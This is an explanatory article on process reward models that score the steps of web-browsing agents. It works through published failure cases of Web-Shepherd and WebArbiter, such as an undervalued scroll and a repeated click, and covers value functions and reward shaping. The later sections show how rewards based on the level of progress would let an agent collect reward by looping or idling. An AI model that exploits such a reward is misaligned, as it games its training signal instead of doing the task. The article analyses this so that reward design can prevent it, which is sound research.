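# Process reward models for web agents: undervalued actions that pay off later, and repeated actions

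## How web agents act and how their steps are scored

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser to carry out a user's instructions. It clicks, types and scrolls through a site until it finishes the task or the run reaches a limit. A long task gives the agent many chances to make mistakes, so researchers often add a process reward model (PRM), a second model that scores each action as the agent works. They can use the scores to steer the agent during a run or to train it afterwards. On long tasks, PRMs often give low scores to actions whose benefit comes only later, and agents often repeat actions that have already failed.

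### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks the agent to change the display name on a profile to "Sam Lee" and save it. The task is invented, but it is of a common kind: Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built a set of browser tasks that includes updating a status and configuring privacy settings. A run might go like this:

| Step | What the agent receives (extract) | What the agent does |
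|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page, with `[31] link 'Edit profile'` | `click [31]` |
| 2 | Top of the settings page, with `[88] textbox 'Display name'` | `fill [88] "Sam Lee"` |
| 3 | The same view, with the new name in the box and no save button | `scroll down` |
| 4 | Lower part of the page, with `[140] button 'Save changes'` | `click [140]` |
| 5 | A notice: "Profile updated" | replies to the user that the name has changed |

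The agent receives an observation at each step, and the whole sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory. The model that proposes the actions is called the policy.

The bracketed entries come from an accessibility tree, a text listing of the elements on a page. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the subset of the page's underlying structure that matters for displaying its content. Each element is listed with its role (link, button, text box), its text and properties such as whether it can take keyboard focus. The agent uses the number in front of each element to name its target, so it chooses where to click from a list. Many agents also receive a screenshot. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the first PRM trained specifically for web navigation, defines an observation as the tree and the screenshot together.

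A web agent can do roughly what a person can with a mouse and keyboard. It can click, type, scroll, press keys, switch tabs, go to an address or go back, and it ends the task with a reply. The names of these actions differ a little between systems. BrowserGym, for example, calls typing `fill` and the reply a message to the user. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) extended this common interface to many sets of web tasks. When an action raises an error, BrowserGym includes the error message in the next observation. In one of the paper's examples, the agent gets an error because it tries to click a search button that is behind an auto-complete menu. A click that does nothing and raises no error is harder to detect, because the page just looks the same as before.

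### What the agent cannot see

At step 3 the save button exists, but nothing in the observation shows it. This is partial observability: the agent acts on an incomplete view of the page and the site. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) gives the usual formal version. At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ that the agent cannot access. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, after which

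$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim Z(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}).$$

$T$ describes how the site responds to the action, and $Z$ describes what part of the result reaches the agent. Both are probability distributions because the same click can have different results.

How much of the page is hidden from the agent depends partly on the researchers' settings. WebArena can optionally limit the tree to the visible part of the page. With that option off, the save button would already be in the list at step 2, and a text-only agent would gain little by scrolling. Any finding about scrolling therefore needs to be interpreted with this setting in mind.

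Other information stays hidden whatever the setting. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of data on the server, which the browser does not display. The agent also lacks a full record of the pages it has seen. Several full pages can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so agents commonly work from the latest observation and their own earlier responses, as *TimeWarp* (2026) describes. At step 4, such an agent no longer has the top of the settings page in its input. Its only record of filling in the name is its earlier response, which is still in the history.

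### Scoring the outcome or the step

An outcome reward model scores a finished trajectory, while a process reward model scores each step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the difference compactly for a problem $q$ and a solution $x$ with steps $x_1, x_2, \dots$:

$$p = \mathrm{ORM}(q, x), \qquad p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t).$$

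For a web agent, $q$ is the user's instruction and $x_t$ is the proposed action. The PRM also receives the current observation, and it can score the action before the browser executes it. In WebArena, a program rather than a reward model gives the official verdict on a task. It inspects the site's records or pages at the end, or compares the agent's answer with a reference.

Researchers can also prompt a general language model, called an LLM judge, to score steps without special training. Kim and colleagues gave their judges a scale from 1 to 5, on which a 3 covers "a preparatory step, but doesn't make immediate progress". By that wording, the scroll at step 3 would get a middling score even if the judge correctly predicted its benefit, and a plausible-looking click could score higher. So some undervaluing may come from the instructions rather than from the judge's inability to predict an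 action's later benefit.

Cost is another objection. In 2025, Kim and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4o tree search over all of WebArena would cost about $14,000. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *WebArbiter* that LLM judges often reward fluent but incorrect actions. Trained PRMs for the web avoid some of the expense. Some output only a number, others check progress against a list of subgoals, and Zhang and colleagues' model writes out a comparison of two candidate actions before choosing one.

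### Where step scores came from

PRMs began in mathematical reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on final answers, using grade-school problems. Without reward models, a model trained with feedback on final answers alone was wrong about as often as one trained on human step-by-step solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but correct reasoning required step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used the harder MATH problems and collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps. When its PRM was used to choose among many sampled solutions, it solved 78% of a test subset and clearly beat an outcome model. Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues,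 2023) produced them automatically. A model completed the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counted as good if any completion reached the right answer.

That change of method also changed what the score means. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM to estimate whether the steps so far were correct, whereas Wang and colleagues measured a step's potential to lead to a correct answer. In algebra the two often agree, and a line such as $5x = 6x - 14$ either follows from the line above it or does not. On the web it is less clear what makes a step correct, because an action such as "scroll down" is neither true nor false. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise argues that, for agents in general, one has to estimate an action's worth from eventual outcomes.

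More recently, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does without step labels. It rewards a model only for predicting outcomes correctly, and the model gets better at checking steps as a result. The argument assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome. That assumption fits proofs better than browsing, where an agent can click the wrong link, go back and still succeed.

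### Why web tasks favour step scores

In mathematics, a model can write many solutions and an outcome model can choose one. Kim and colleagues point out that an agent cannot book a flight eight times and keep the best booking, because the airline will not refund the other tickets. A person or a program therefore has to assess such an action before the agent takes it.

Dihan and colleagues distinguish safe actions, which change only temporary things such as the scroll position, from destructive actions, which change lasting data and may be impossible to undo. Their system classifies actions by the browser's network traffic. A request that only fetches data is usually safe, while one that posts, updates or deletes data usually is not. In the profile task, only the click on "Save changes" is destructive by this standard. Destructive actions are less of a problem in a test environment such as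 WebArena, where researchers can restore a site to its initial state in a few seconds to a minute and so could compare whole attempts. Live sites offer no such reset.

The other reason to score each step is that a single final reward doesn't show which step caused a failure. If the agent had clicked "Cancel" at step 4, the final reward would mark the run as a failure without showing that steps 1 to 3 were fine. This problem gets worse as runs get longer. In Kim and colleagues' training data, the median human demonstration took about 5 actions on easy tasks and about 20 on hard ones, and some took more than 40.

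*ARBOR* (2026) reports that outcome-only reward remains the dominant way to train agents that search for information. When all attempts at a question succeed or all fail, they earn the same outcome reward, which gives no basis for reinforcing one attempt over another, but step scores can still distinguish between them.

### Three uses of a step score

The simplest use is best-of-n action selection. The policy proposes $n$ candidate actions, the PRM scores each, and the agent executes the one with the highest score:

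$$a_t = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n} r\big(o_t, a_t^{(i)}\big).$$

Kim and colleagues sampled 20 outputs from the policy at each step and kept the five most frequent actions as candidates. If candidates' scores tied, the agent executed the one the policy had proposed more often. This method is also called "best-of-n", although in mathematics the term usually means choosing among complete solutions. Here, a bad choice changes the page that the agent has to work with next.

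A step score can also guide a search. Dihan and colleagues keep a queue of proposed but unexecuted actions, including actions from earlier pages. Their program picks from the whole queue, returning to an earlier page first if necessary. An undervalued scroll stays in the queue unless the program drops it, so it may still be executed later. Besides the score, the ranking also favours safe actions early and postpones destructive ones.

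The remaining use of step scores is to train the policy to propose better actions. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) adds step rewards to the sparse outcome reward for agents that operate graphical interfaces. *OpAgent* (2026) combines the two kinds of signal for a web agent, using fixed rules to reward each step and a judge that looks at screenshots of the whole trajectory. A systematic scoring error probably does more lasting harm in training than in selection, since the policy can learn to avoid the undervalued action altogether.

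### The task sets

Most studies of these methods draw on a small group of task sets, many of which Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe:

- In *Mind2Web* (2023), Deng, Gu and colleagues collected over 2,000 tasks from 137 real websites, with recordings of the actions people took.
- WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted working sites, among them a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service.
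- WebArena-Lite is a subset of 165 WebArena tasks with corrected success checks, which *WebATLAS* (2025) describes as a smaller, quality-controlled alternative.
- VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images, such as comparing product photographs.
- *WorkArena* (2024) covers basic jobs in enterprise software, such as sorting a list or filling in a form.
- *WorkArena++* (2024) chains such jobs into longer office workflows.
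- AssistantBench has 214 realistic tasks that require gathering information from several websites.
- WebShop asks an agent to find products in an online catalogue that meet a user's preferences and constraints.

### Undervalued actions and repeated actions

In one failed run that Kim and colleagues reproduce, the agent needed to scroll to find a save button but clicked a less useful element, because the scoring did not account for what scrolling would reveal. The same mistake could happen at step 3 of the profile task, where scrolling changes nothing in the profile but a link labelled "Account" looks like progress towards the goal. The PRM can rank the two correctly only if it accounts for a button that is not in the observation.

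Repeating an action is a failure when it makes no progress. For example, an agent enters a search query, runs into a minor problem, and keeps entering the same query until the task fails. But some tasks require repetition. A long page may need three scrolls, and Zhou and colleagues mention a task, copying all of Facebook's code repositories, that requires many near-identical operations.

Undervaluing is a scoring error, whereas repetition is agent behaviour that can occur without a PRM, as when Zhou and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 repeat invalid actions in 2023. A PRM can make repetition rarer or more common. A low score for the repeated action will stop it if the policy has also proposed a different one. But if the PRM fails to account for what the previous attempt did, it may score the same click as progress again and cause the agent to repeat it. The two failures can also combine, when the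 PRM undervalues a scroll that would have got the agent unstuck. Even a tie can be harmful under Kim and colleagues' rule, which picks the tied action that the policy proposed most often. For an agent caught in a loop, that is likely to be the action it has just tried.

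## What reading failed runs showed

Chae, Kim and colleagues, who developed Web-Shepherd, gave the first detailed account of both failures. They released the model in May 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year. They examined runs in which Web-Shepherd had chosen an agent's actions, and named the most common mistakes they found. Some of those mistakes seem to follow from what the model's score counts.

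### How Web-Shepherd scores an action

Web-Shepherd first turns the user's instruction and the address of the starting page into a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five. It has not yet received the pages the agent will visit, so the checklist is partly a guess about how the site works.

At each step, the model then receives the instruction, the checklist, the run so far, the current page, the proposed action and the agent's stated reason for that action, which researchers call the agent's "thought". It writes a paragraph of feedback and labels every checklist item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". In one example from the paper, the instruction is to find the warranty period of a MacBook on a retailer's site. The checklist has three items: search for the product, open its page, and locate the warranty information. For typing the product's name into the search box, the model labeled the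 search "Yes" and the other two items "No". It labeled all three items "No" for a click elsewhere on the page.

To get finer scores than three labels allow, Chae and colleagues use the probability that the model assigns to each label. With the index for the items written out, the score is

$$r_k(o,a)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{Yes}\mid I,C,o,a,F_k)+0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress}\mid I,C,o,a,F_k)\Big],$$

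$$r(o,a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(o,a).$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, $C$ the checklist, $o$ the observation and $a$ the proposed action. $L$ is the number of items on the checklist, and $P_l$ is the probability of a label for item $l$. The model generates $K$ separate responses, five in the experiments, and $F_k$ is the feedback in response $k$. A "Yes" counts as 1, an "In Progress" as 1/2 and a "No" as 0. (The published equation omits the division by $K$ needed for the average described in the text, but this doesn't affect the ranking of the candidates.) If the model gave its labels a probability of 1 in the warranty example, typing the product's name would score 1/3 and the stray click 0.

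The reward model is instructed to count a checklist item as satisfied if the agent completed it at any earlier step. Late in a run, much of the score is therefore credit for past work, which all candidate actions should receive equally, so only the unfinished items can distinguish them. An action that only prepares for completing an item can earn at most half of that item's credit. On a five-item checklist, that is 0.1, while a click that appears to complete the item can earn 0.2.

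### Thirty successes and thirty failures

For their case study, Chae and colleagues sampled 30 successful and 30 failed runs and plotted the scores over each run. The scores rose steadily in the successful runs and stayed fairly flat in the failed ones.

Some of that rise is built into the method. Completed items keep their credit, so the score will climb in any run that works through the checklist, provided the model recognises completed subgoals. The curves are good evidence that it often does, but much weaker evidence about how well it ranks candidate actions at a single step, such as a scroll and a click. A flat curve is also hard to interpret, because the checklist stays the same whether the agent is scrolling down a long page or repeatedly clicking a button that does nothing.

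Chae and colleagues also report the three most frequent sources of error:

- **Failure to anticipate later reward.** Their example is a low score for a scroll that would have revealed the desired information at the next step.
- **Misreading the current state.** Often the model did not account for the effect of earlier actions, and needless repetition followed.
- **Invented checklist items.** A checklist might include filtering the results on a site that has no filter.

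They give no counts for any of these errors, so undervaluing a scroll could have caused most of the failures or only a few. They also do not say who classified the errors, whether one run could contain several, or whether they looked for errors in the successful runs too.

### The scroll that lost to a click

The appendix shows one run for each kind of error. In the run with the hidden save button, the agent's task was to change an address. The useless click scored 0.754 and the scroll scored 0.588, so the agent clicked.

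The policy proposed the scroll, but Web-Shepherd ranked it below the click, so the scoring was at fault in this case. In the caption, Chae and colleagues instead attribute the mistake to the agent, which they say failed "to properly anticipate future rewards".

Web-Shepherd's printed verdicts are the same for both actions, with four items marked "Yes" and one marked "No", even though the scores differ. Counting those labels would have given both actions 0.8, so the difference must have come from the probabilities behind the labels, or from responses other than the printed one.

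Web-Shepherd marked the scroll's unfinished item "No" instead of "In Progress", which fits the diagnosis that the model failed to anticipate the button. But the half credit for "In Progress" would have raised the scroll's total by at most 0.1, to 0.688, still below the click's. Part of the gap therefore has another source. Web-Shepherd may have given the click too much credit for the unfinished item in some of its responses, or given the scroll too little for items the agent had already completed.

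There is little evidence that a shortage of good scrolls in the training data caused the problem. Chae and colleagues asked human annotators to invent and complete tasks on real websites, and treated the annotators' actions as correct. They then sampled other actions from several language models and used rules to discard those that might also have been valid. This left 30,960 rejected actions and 9,473 correct ones. Scrolling was among the three most common human actions, and scrolls made up a smaller share of the rejected actions than of the correct ones. If these proportions affected the model, they should have made it mildly prefer scrolling.

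The agent's stated reasons may matter more. The human annotators recorded no reasons, so Chae and colleagues had another model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, write them afterwards. They gave it a screenshot taken after the action, so it could use what a scroll had revealed to explain the scroll. A working agent has to write its reason before it acts, and in one of the paper's examples that reason begins "Explore more content or categories". A reward model trained on reasons written with hindsight might give such a vague one a low score. Chae and colleagues report no test of this hypothesis.

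### The repeated click

In the second appendix example, the agent was working on a task about the prices of EYZUTAK products and clicked an element it had already clicked. The repeated click scored 0.655, and the alternative scored 0.582.

The paper is unclear about which model caused the repetition. In a passage about Web-Shepherd, which takes no actions, Chae and colleagues write that misinterpretation leads "the model to repeat actions unnecessarily". In the caption, they write that the agent ignores its previous actions. The scores suggest that both contributed, since the agent's policy proposed the repeated action and Web-Shepherd ranked it first. It is unknown whether the alternative would have got the agent any further.

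The scoring prompt in the appendix has a field for the trajectory, and Chae and colleagues instruct Web-Shepherd to use it, including the steps already completed. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Web-Shepherd had no record of the earlier click. They do not specify whether the trajectory contains the earlier pages or only the earlier actions and reasons. If it contains only the actions and reasons, Web-Shepherd could identify the repeated click but would have to infer the result of the first one from the current page.

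The labels may also favour repetition. The 1-to-5 scale that Chae and colleagues wrote for prompted LLM judges assigns a "redundant" action the lowest score, 1. Web-Shepherd's instructions contain no equivalent. If the agent repeats an action that completed an item, the item is still labelled "Yes", and a second attempt at an unfinished item can be labelled "In Progress" like the first. The formula subtracts nothing for repetition, so a repeated action scores lower only if the model lowers its labels.

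### Checklists for features that did not exist

In the remaining appendix example, which involves a product called the Chloe tank, Web-Shepherd's checklist included a customer reviews section and a product page that did not exist on the site. The two candidate actions scored 0.014 and 0.012.

An impossible checklist item may not change the ranking, because it can lower every candidate's score equally. But if most of the checklist is impossible, all scores end up near zero, and the agent's next action depends on a difference of two thousandths. An invented item can also distort the ranking by raising the score of an action that seems to pursue it.

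To measure the quality of the checklists, Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 against reference checklists, partly on whether any items were incorrect or irrelevant. On that criterion, the larger version of Web-Shepherd, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 4.07, while a separate model of the same size, trained only to write checklists, averaged 4.50. Better training could probably prevent some of these errors, although we can't tell from an average rating how many checklists contained an invented item.

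### How WebArbiter compares two actions

Zhang and colleagues designed WebArbiter, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, to do without a fixed checklist. It receives two candidate actions at a time, along with the agent's reason for each. It also receives the instruction, the accessibility tree, the addresses of the starting page and the current page, and a record of past actions and reasons. Its output has four parts:

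1. a summary of the current state of the task
2. a set of criteria for this particular decision, with weights
3. a written comparison of the two actions
4. a verdict for one of them

Zhang and colleagues call the criteria "principles". In one case, these were correct reference to the page element, alignment with the goal, and efficiency. WebArbiter writes them with the current page in its input, so they can reflect what the site offers at that moment, whereas Web-Shepherd fixes its checklist at the start.

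WebArbiter compares actions in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. To choose among five candidates, Zhang and colleagues run a knockout tournament, so one wrong comparison can eliminate the best action.

The training used pairs of correct and rejected actions from Chae and colleagues' dataset, and had two stages. In the first, called distillation, a stronger model wrote justifications for about 10,000 pairs, and WebArbiter learned to reproduce them. The stronger model was OpenAI's o3. Zhang and colleagues considered this insufficient, since a student model also picks up its teacher's biases. They therefore used the remaining pairs, about 20,000, for reinforcement learning, with the objective

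$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,\hat y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

$x$ is everything the model receives for one comparison, and $\hat y$ is its verdict. The reward $R$ is $+1$ if the verdict matches the label in the dataset and $-1$ if it does not. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood after distillation. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, and the constant $\beta$ (0.001) sets the penalty for that difference.

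WebArbiter's reward depends only on the verdict, so a justification with a false step earns the same $+1$ as a sound one if the verdict is right. The justifications are easy to read and useful for spotting errors, but the reinforcement learning does not directly train them to explain accurately why the model prefers one action.

### Two disagreements on GitLab

Zhang and colleagues describe two cases from GitLab, WebArena's code-hosting site, in which WebArbiter chose well and Web-Shepherd chose badly. In both cases, the checklist didn't capture the benefit of an action.

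In one, the user asked the agent to go to a particular merge request (a proposed change to the code) that concerned a 404 link. The agent had to check whether its author had replied, and then either thank the author or send a reminder. The page listed several merge requests, none of them clearly the right one. The agent could open one of them anyway or click the search box. These are the labels that Web-Shepherd gave, with the score that each set would produce if the model were certain:

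| Checklist item | Open a listed merge request | Click the search box |
|---|---|---|
| Access merge request details | Yes | No |
| Review merge request content | Yes | No |
| Check for author response | No | No |
| Send reminder if no response | No | No |
| Confirm task completion | No | No |
| Score if certain | 0.4 | 0 |

This is the same mistake as with the scroll. Searching was the way to find the right merge request, but it completed no checklist item, and Web-Shepherd did not even label it "In Progress". Opening an arbitrary merge request counted as completing two items, because neither required it to be the right one. A more specific checklist ("open the merge request about the 404 link") might have prevented the error without better prediction of what the search would reveal.

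WebArbiter correctly chose to click the search box, but rated the click as "limited progress" because it only places the cursor in the box. It rejected the other action because that action opened an unrelated merge request. WebArbiter got the answer right mainly by recognising a bad alternative, so this case provides little evidence about whether it can estimate the value of a search.

The other task was to create a milestone, GitLab's term for a dated project goal. GitLab offers this under "Issues", which was already in the menu, but Web-Shepherd gave a higher score to clicking "Project information", an unnecessary detour. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for procedurally typical steps when a site has several routes to the same function. The printed checklist suggests a more specific cause. One item was to locate the milestone option "in Project Information", so clicking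 there earned "In Progress" and clicking "Issues" earned "No". If the other labels were equal, the detour would score 0.375 and "Issues" 0.25. Web-Shepherd scored the actions consistently with its checklist, but the checklist pointed to the wrong part of the site. This makes the case more similar to the Chloe tank than to the undervalued scroll.

### Where WebArbiter went wrong

Zhang and colleagues also describe two tasks on GitLab where WebArbiter failed. In the first, the user asked to see a to-do list, and the dashboard had a link to it. One candidate action was to click the link, and the other was to hover the mouse over it. WebArbiter selected the hover, which did nothing on that page, so the agent wasted a step.

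Zhang and colleagues call this a safe-action bias, because WebArbiter had given "correctness and safety" the largest weight, 40%. The justification only partly fits that label. WebArbiter rated both actions high on correctness and safety, and favored hovering for better task progress and efficiency. The cautious reasoning appears under task progress, where WebArbiter favored hovering because it "preserves flexibility while gathering information without committing to navigation".

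WebArbiter gave too much credit to an action that revealed nothing, whereas Web-Shepherd gave too little to a scroll that would have revealed something useful. Raising the score of every exploratory action would therefore correct Web-Shepherd's error but make WebArbiter's worse. The reward model needs to predict what a particular action will reveal on a particular page.

The failure could also lead to repeated actions. After a hover with no effect, the page is unchanged and the agent may face the same choice again. The record of past actions would then be WebArbiter's only basis for a different choice. The published example covers a single step, so it doesn't show whether the agent repeated the action.

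In the second failure, the user wanted to set a GitLab status to "Enjoying life". One candidate's stated reason was to use the "Set status" option, but it would have clicked element 6780 instead of the correct element, 6678. The other candidate would have opened the profile editor. WebArbiter judged both element numbers correct and chose the candidate with the wrong one. One of its own principles was that the element reference should be correct, yet it apparently relied on the agent's description of the click and did not check the number against the page.

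The printed weights add up to 110% in this case and 90% in the milestone case, so WebArbiter evidently does not calculate its verdict from them. This is another reason to be careful about assuming that a stated justification caused the choice.

Zhang and colleagues link both failures to WebArbiter's text-only input and suggest adding screenshots, feedback from the environment or an explicit check of element numbers. Screenshots might help with the wrong-element failure, but they seem less promising for the hover because a screenshot taken beforehand does not show what hovering will do. Trying the hover and observing the result would show this, and it would take little effort and usually do no harm.

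### From examples to rates and causes

The address task alone shows that a trained PRM can rank a useful scroll below a useless click. The examples also show what to look for, such as a preparatory action that gets no partial credit or an earlier click that keeps its high score.

These cases don't establish how often such errors occur. Chae and colleagues published no counts, and even with counts, 30 failed runs would give only a rough estimate. If 10 of them had contained an undervalued scroll, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Reading only failures would also miss the runs in which an agent recovered from the same error and succeeded. The cases from Zhang and colleagues are even less useful for estimating a rate, since they chose the two disagreements to illustrate WebArbiter's advantages over a competitor. They describe WebArbiter's own failures as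 recurring but give no numbers. All these searches used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, both from 2024, as the policy, and newer agents may fail in different proportions.

Finding the cause requires an experiment. In the address task, nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded after scrolling, because it might have made another mistake further down the page. Researchers could restore the site, return to the same step, scroll and let the agent continue. For the repeated click, they could score the same action with and without the record of earlier actions, or with the results of those actions added. Neither group reports such a test for its published cases.

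## Why a step score can miss a later payoff

In the address task, Web-Shepherd ranked a useless click above a useful scroll. Its score mostly measures how much of the checklist the agent has completed, but the better action is the one that leaves the agent more likely to finish the task. Reinforcement learning, the field that studies how agents learn from rewards, has standard definitions for this kind of future value. We can use them to calculate the value of a scroll and to work out which kinds of step score would reward an agent for repeating actions.

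### Value, action value and advantage

Suppose a task pays a reward of 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, a paper on PRMs for language-model agents, define the action value $Q$ as the average final reward when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the policy $\pi$ chooses every action after that:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r \mid s,\ a,\ \text{then } \pi\big].$$

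With rewards of 0 and 1, this average is simply the probability of success. The state value $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions the policy might choose in that state, and the advantage $A$ is the difference between them:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a),\qquad A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average action in that state. Some tasks also give rewards at intermediate steps. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the general form, in which the agent maximises $r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

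None of these definitions refers to the progress the agent has made so far. Progress and value usually rise together, since completed subgoals tend to make success more likely, but not always. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. Going to the login page takes the agent further from the comment box but raises its chance of success. Conversely, an agent that has completed nine of ten items and then deletes the user's account has a high progress score and no chance of success.

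### A scroll and a wrong click, in numbers

In an invented version of the profile task, the checklist has four items: open the settings page, enter the new name, save it, and confirm the change. The agent has completed the first two. The visible part of the page has a link labelled "Account" but no save button. The policy proposes two actions, scrolling down and clicking that link.

Suppose a PRM scores them by Web-Shepherd's rule, with full credit for a completed item and half credit for one in progress. It is certain about the two completed items and gives no credit for the confirmation. For saving, it gives "In Progress" a probability of 0.08 with the scroll and 0.80 with the click:

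$$\text{score(scroll)}=\frac{1+1+0.5\times0.08}{4}=0.51,\qquad \text{score(click)}=\frac{1+1+0.5\times0.80}{4}=0.60.$$

The true chances depend on where the save button is. Say the button is further down on 80% of pages that look like this one. On those pages, clicking "Account" discards the new name, and the agent recovers in one run out of five. On the other 20%, the button is on the account page, and the site carries the new name over.

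| Action | Success if the button is further down (80%) | Success if it is on the account page (20%) | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Account" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Scroll, then use the button if it appears, or else click "Account" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The last column is the weighted average, which is $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.90=0.94$ for the scroll and $0.8\times0.20+0.2\times0.90=0.34$ for the click. The PRM scores the click 0.09 higher than the scroll, although the scroll's weighted average is 0.60 higher.

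If the policy scrolls 30% of the time in this state and clicks "Account" otherwise, the state value is $0.3\times0.94+0.7\times0.34=0.52$. The advantage is then $+0.42$ for the scroll and $-0.18$ for the click.

### What looking is worth

The value of the information from scrolling is the agent's expected success if it chooses after seeing the rest of the page, minus its expected success if it makes the best choice without scrolling. In the example, the only option without scrolling is to click "Account", so the scroll is worth $0.94-0.34=0.60$.

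Some of that gain is really access. The scroll shows the agent where the button is, but it also makes the button available to click. To separate the two, suppose the agent could commit to either route without looking. Let $q(a,w)$ be the chance of success of route $a$ when the rest of the page is $w$. The value of the information alone is

$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_a q(a,w)\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_w\big[q(a,w)\big].$$

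An agent that commits to a button further down the page would succeed in $0.8\times0.95=0.76$ of cases, assuming it fails whenever no such button exists. This is higher than 0.34, so the information alone adds $0.94-0.76=0.18$ to the success rate, and access to the button adds the other $0.76-0.34=0.42$. Both gains disappear if the agent already receives the whole page as text.

After scrolling, the agent can still click "Account", so if it chooses well, a scroll can lower its chance of success only by using up a step. Losing a step is sometimes significant. Xi and colleagues limited their WebShop runs to six rounds of interaction, so one scroll would use a sixth of the limit.

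An exploratory action is worth a step only if it gives the agent information that could change what it does next or opens a route that was closed before. The hover that WebArbiter preferred provided no such information and opened no new route.

### Paying for the level of progress

In best-of-n selection, the agent only compares scores within a single step. During training, however, the policy learns to maximise the sum of its rewards over a whole run, so it matters a lot whether each step's reward is based on the level of progress or the change in progress.

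Suppose the site now keeps the new name when the agent leaves the page, and the agent repeats a three-step loop. Progress starts at 0.50.

| Step | Progress afterwards | Reward for the level | Reward for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open "Account" | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Open "Privacy" | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Return to the settings page | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Total for the loop | | 1.65 | 0.00 |

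If the reward for each step is the level of progress reached, every trip round the loop earns 1.65. Saving the name and confirming it would take two steps and end the run. Those steps would earn 0.75 and 1.00, plus an extra reward of 1 for success, for a total of 2.75. An agent with a limit of 20 steps could instead go round the loop six times and then finish, for a total of $6\times1.65+2.75=12.65$. It could also collect reward without a loop, since an action that does nothing earns 0.50 each time. If the reward is instead the change in progress, each of these detours earns a total of zero.

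A similar mistake occurred in an early experiment on reward design. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

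Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give an example in which each move has a reward of −1 and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back earns $(-1+3)+(-1)=+1$, so the agent can accumulate reward indefinitely by going back and forth. If moving away from the goal also carries a penalty of 3, the same two moves earn $-2$.

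### Potential-based shaping

Adding extra rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of it that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is, and adds to each step the reward

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

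where $s'$ is the state that follows. Over a whole run, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the potential at the end of the run is zero, what remains is

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

This total depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every route from that state. The new action value is therefore $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the ranking of actions by value stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, not only the best one.

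The guarantee does not require a good potential. A poor one may slow learning, but it cannot make a worse policy optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless one makes further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless.)

A count of completed subgoals can serve as the potential. In one of the original experiments, which Klassen summarises, an agent on a grid had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

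$$\Phi(s)=-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals completed and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each new flag therefore raised the potential by $t/5$. This is very close to a checklist score, except that the agent was paid only when the count changed.

The guarantee holds only if the shaping reward uses the same discount as the agent's total reward, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) specifies. Suppose an agent discounts by 0.9 but receives the plain changes from the table. The loop then has a positive total reward again, $0.10-0.9\times0.05-0.81\times0.05=0.0145$, because the gain comes before the losses and is discounted less.

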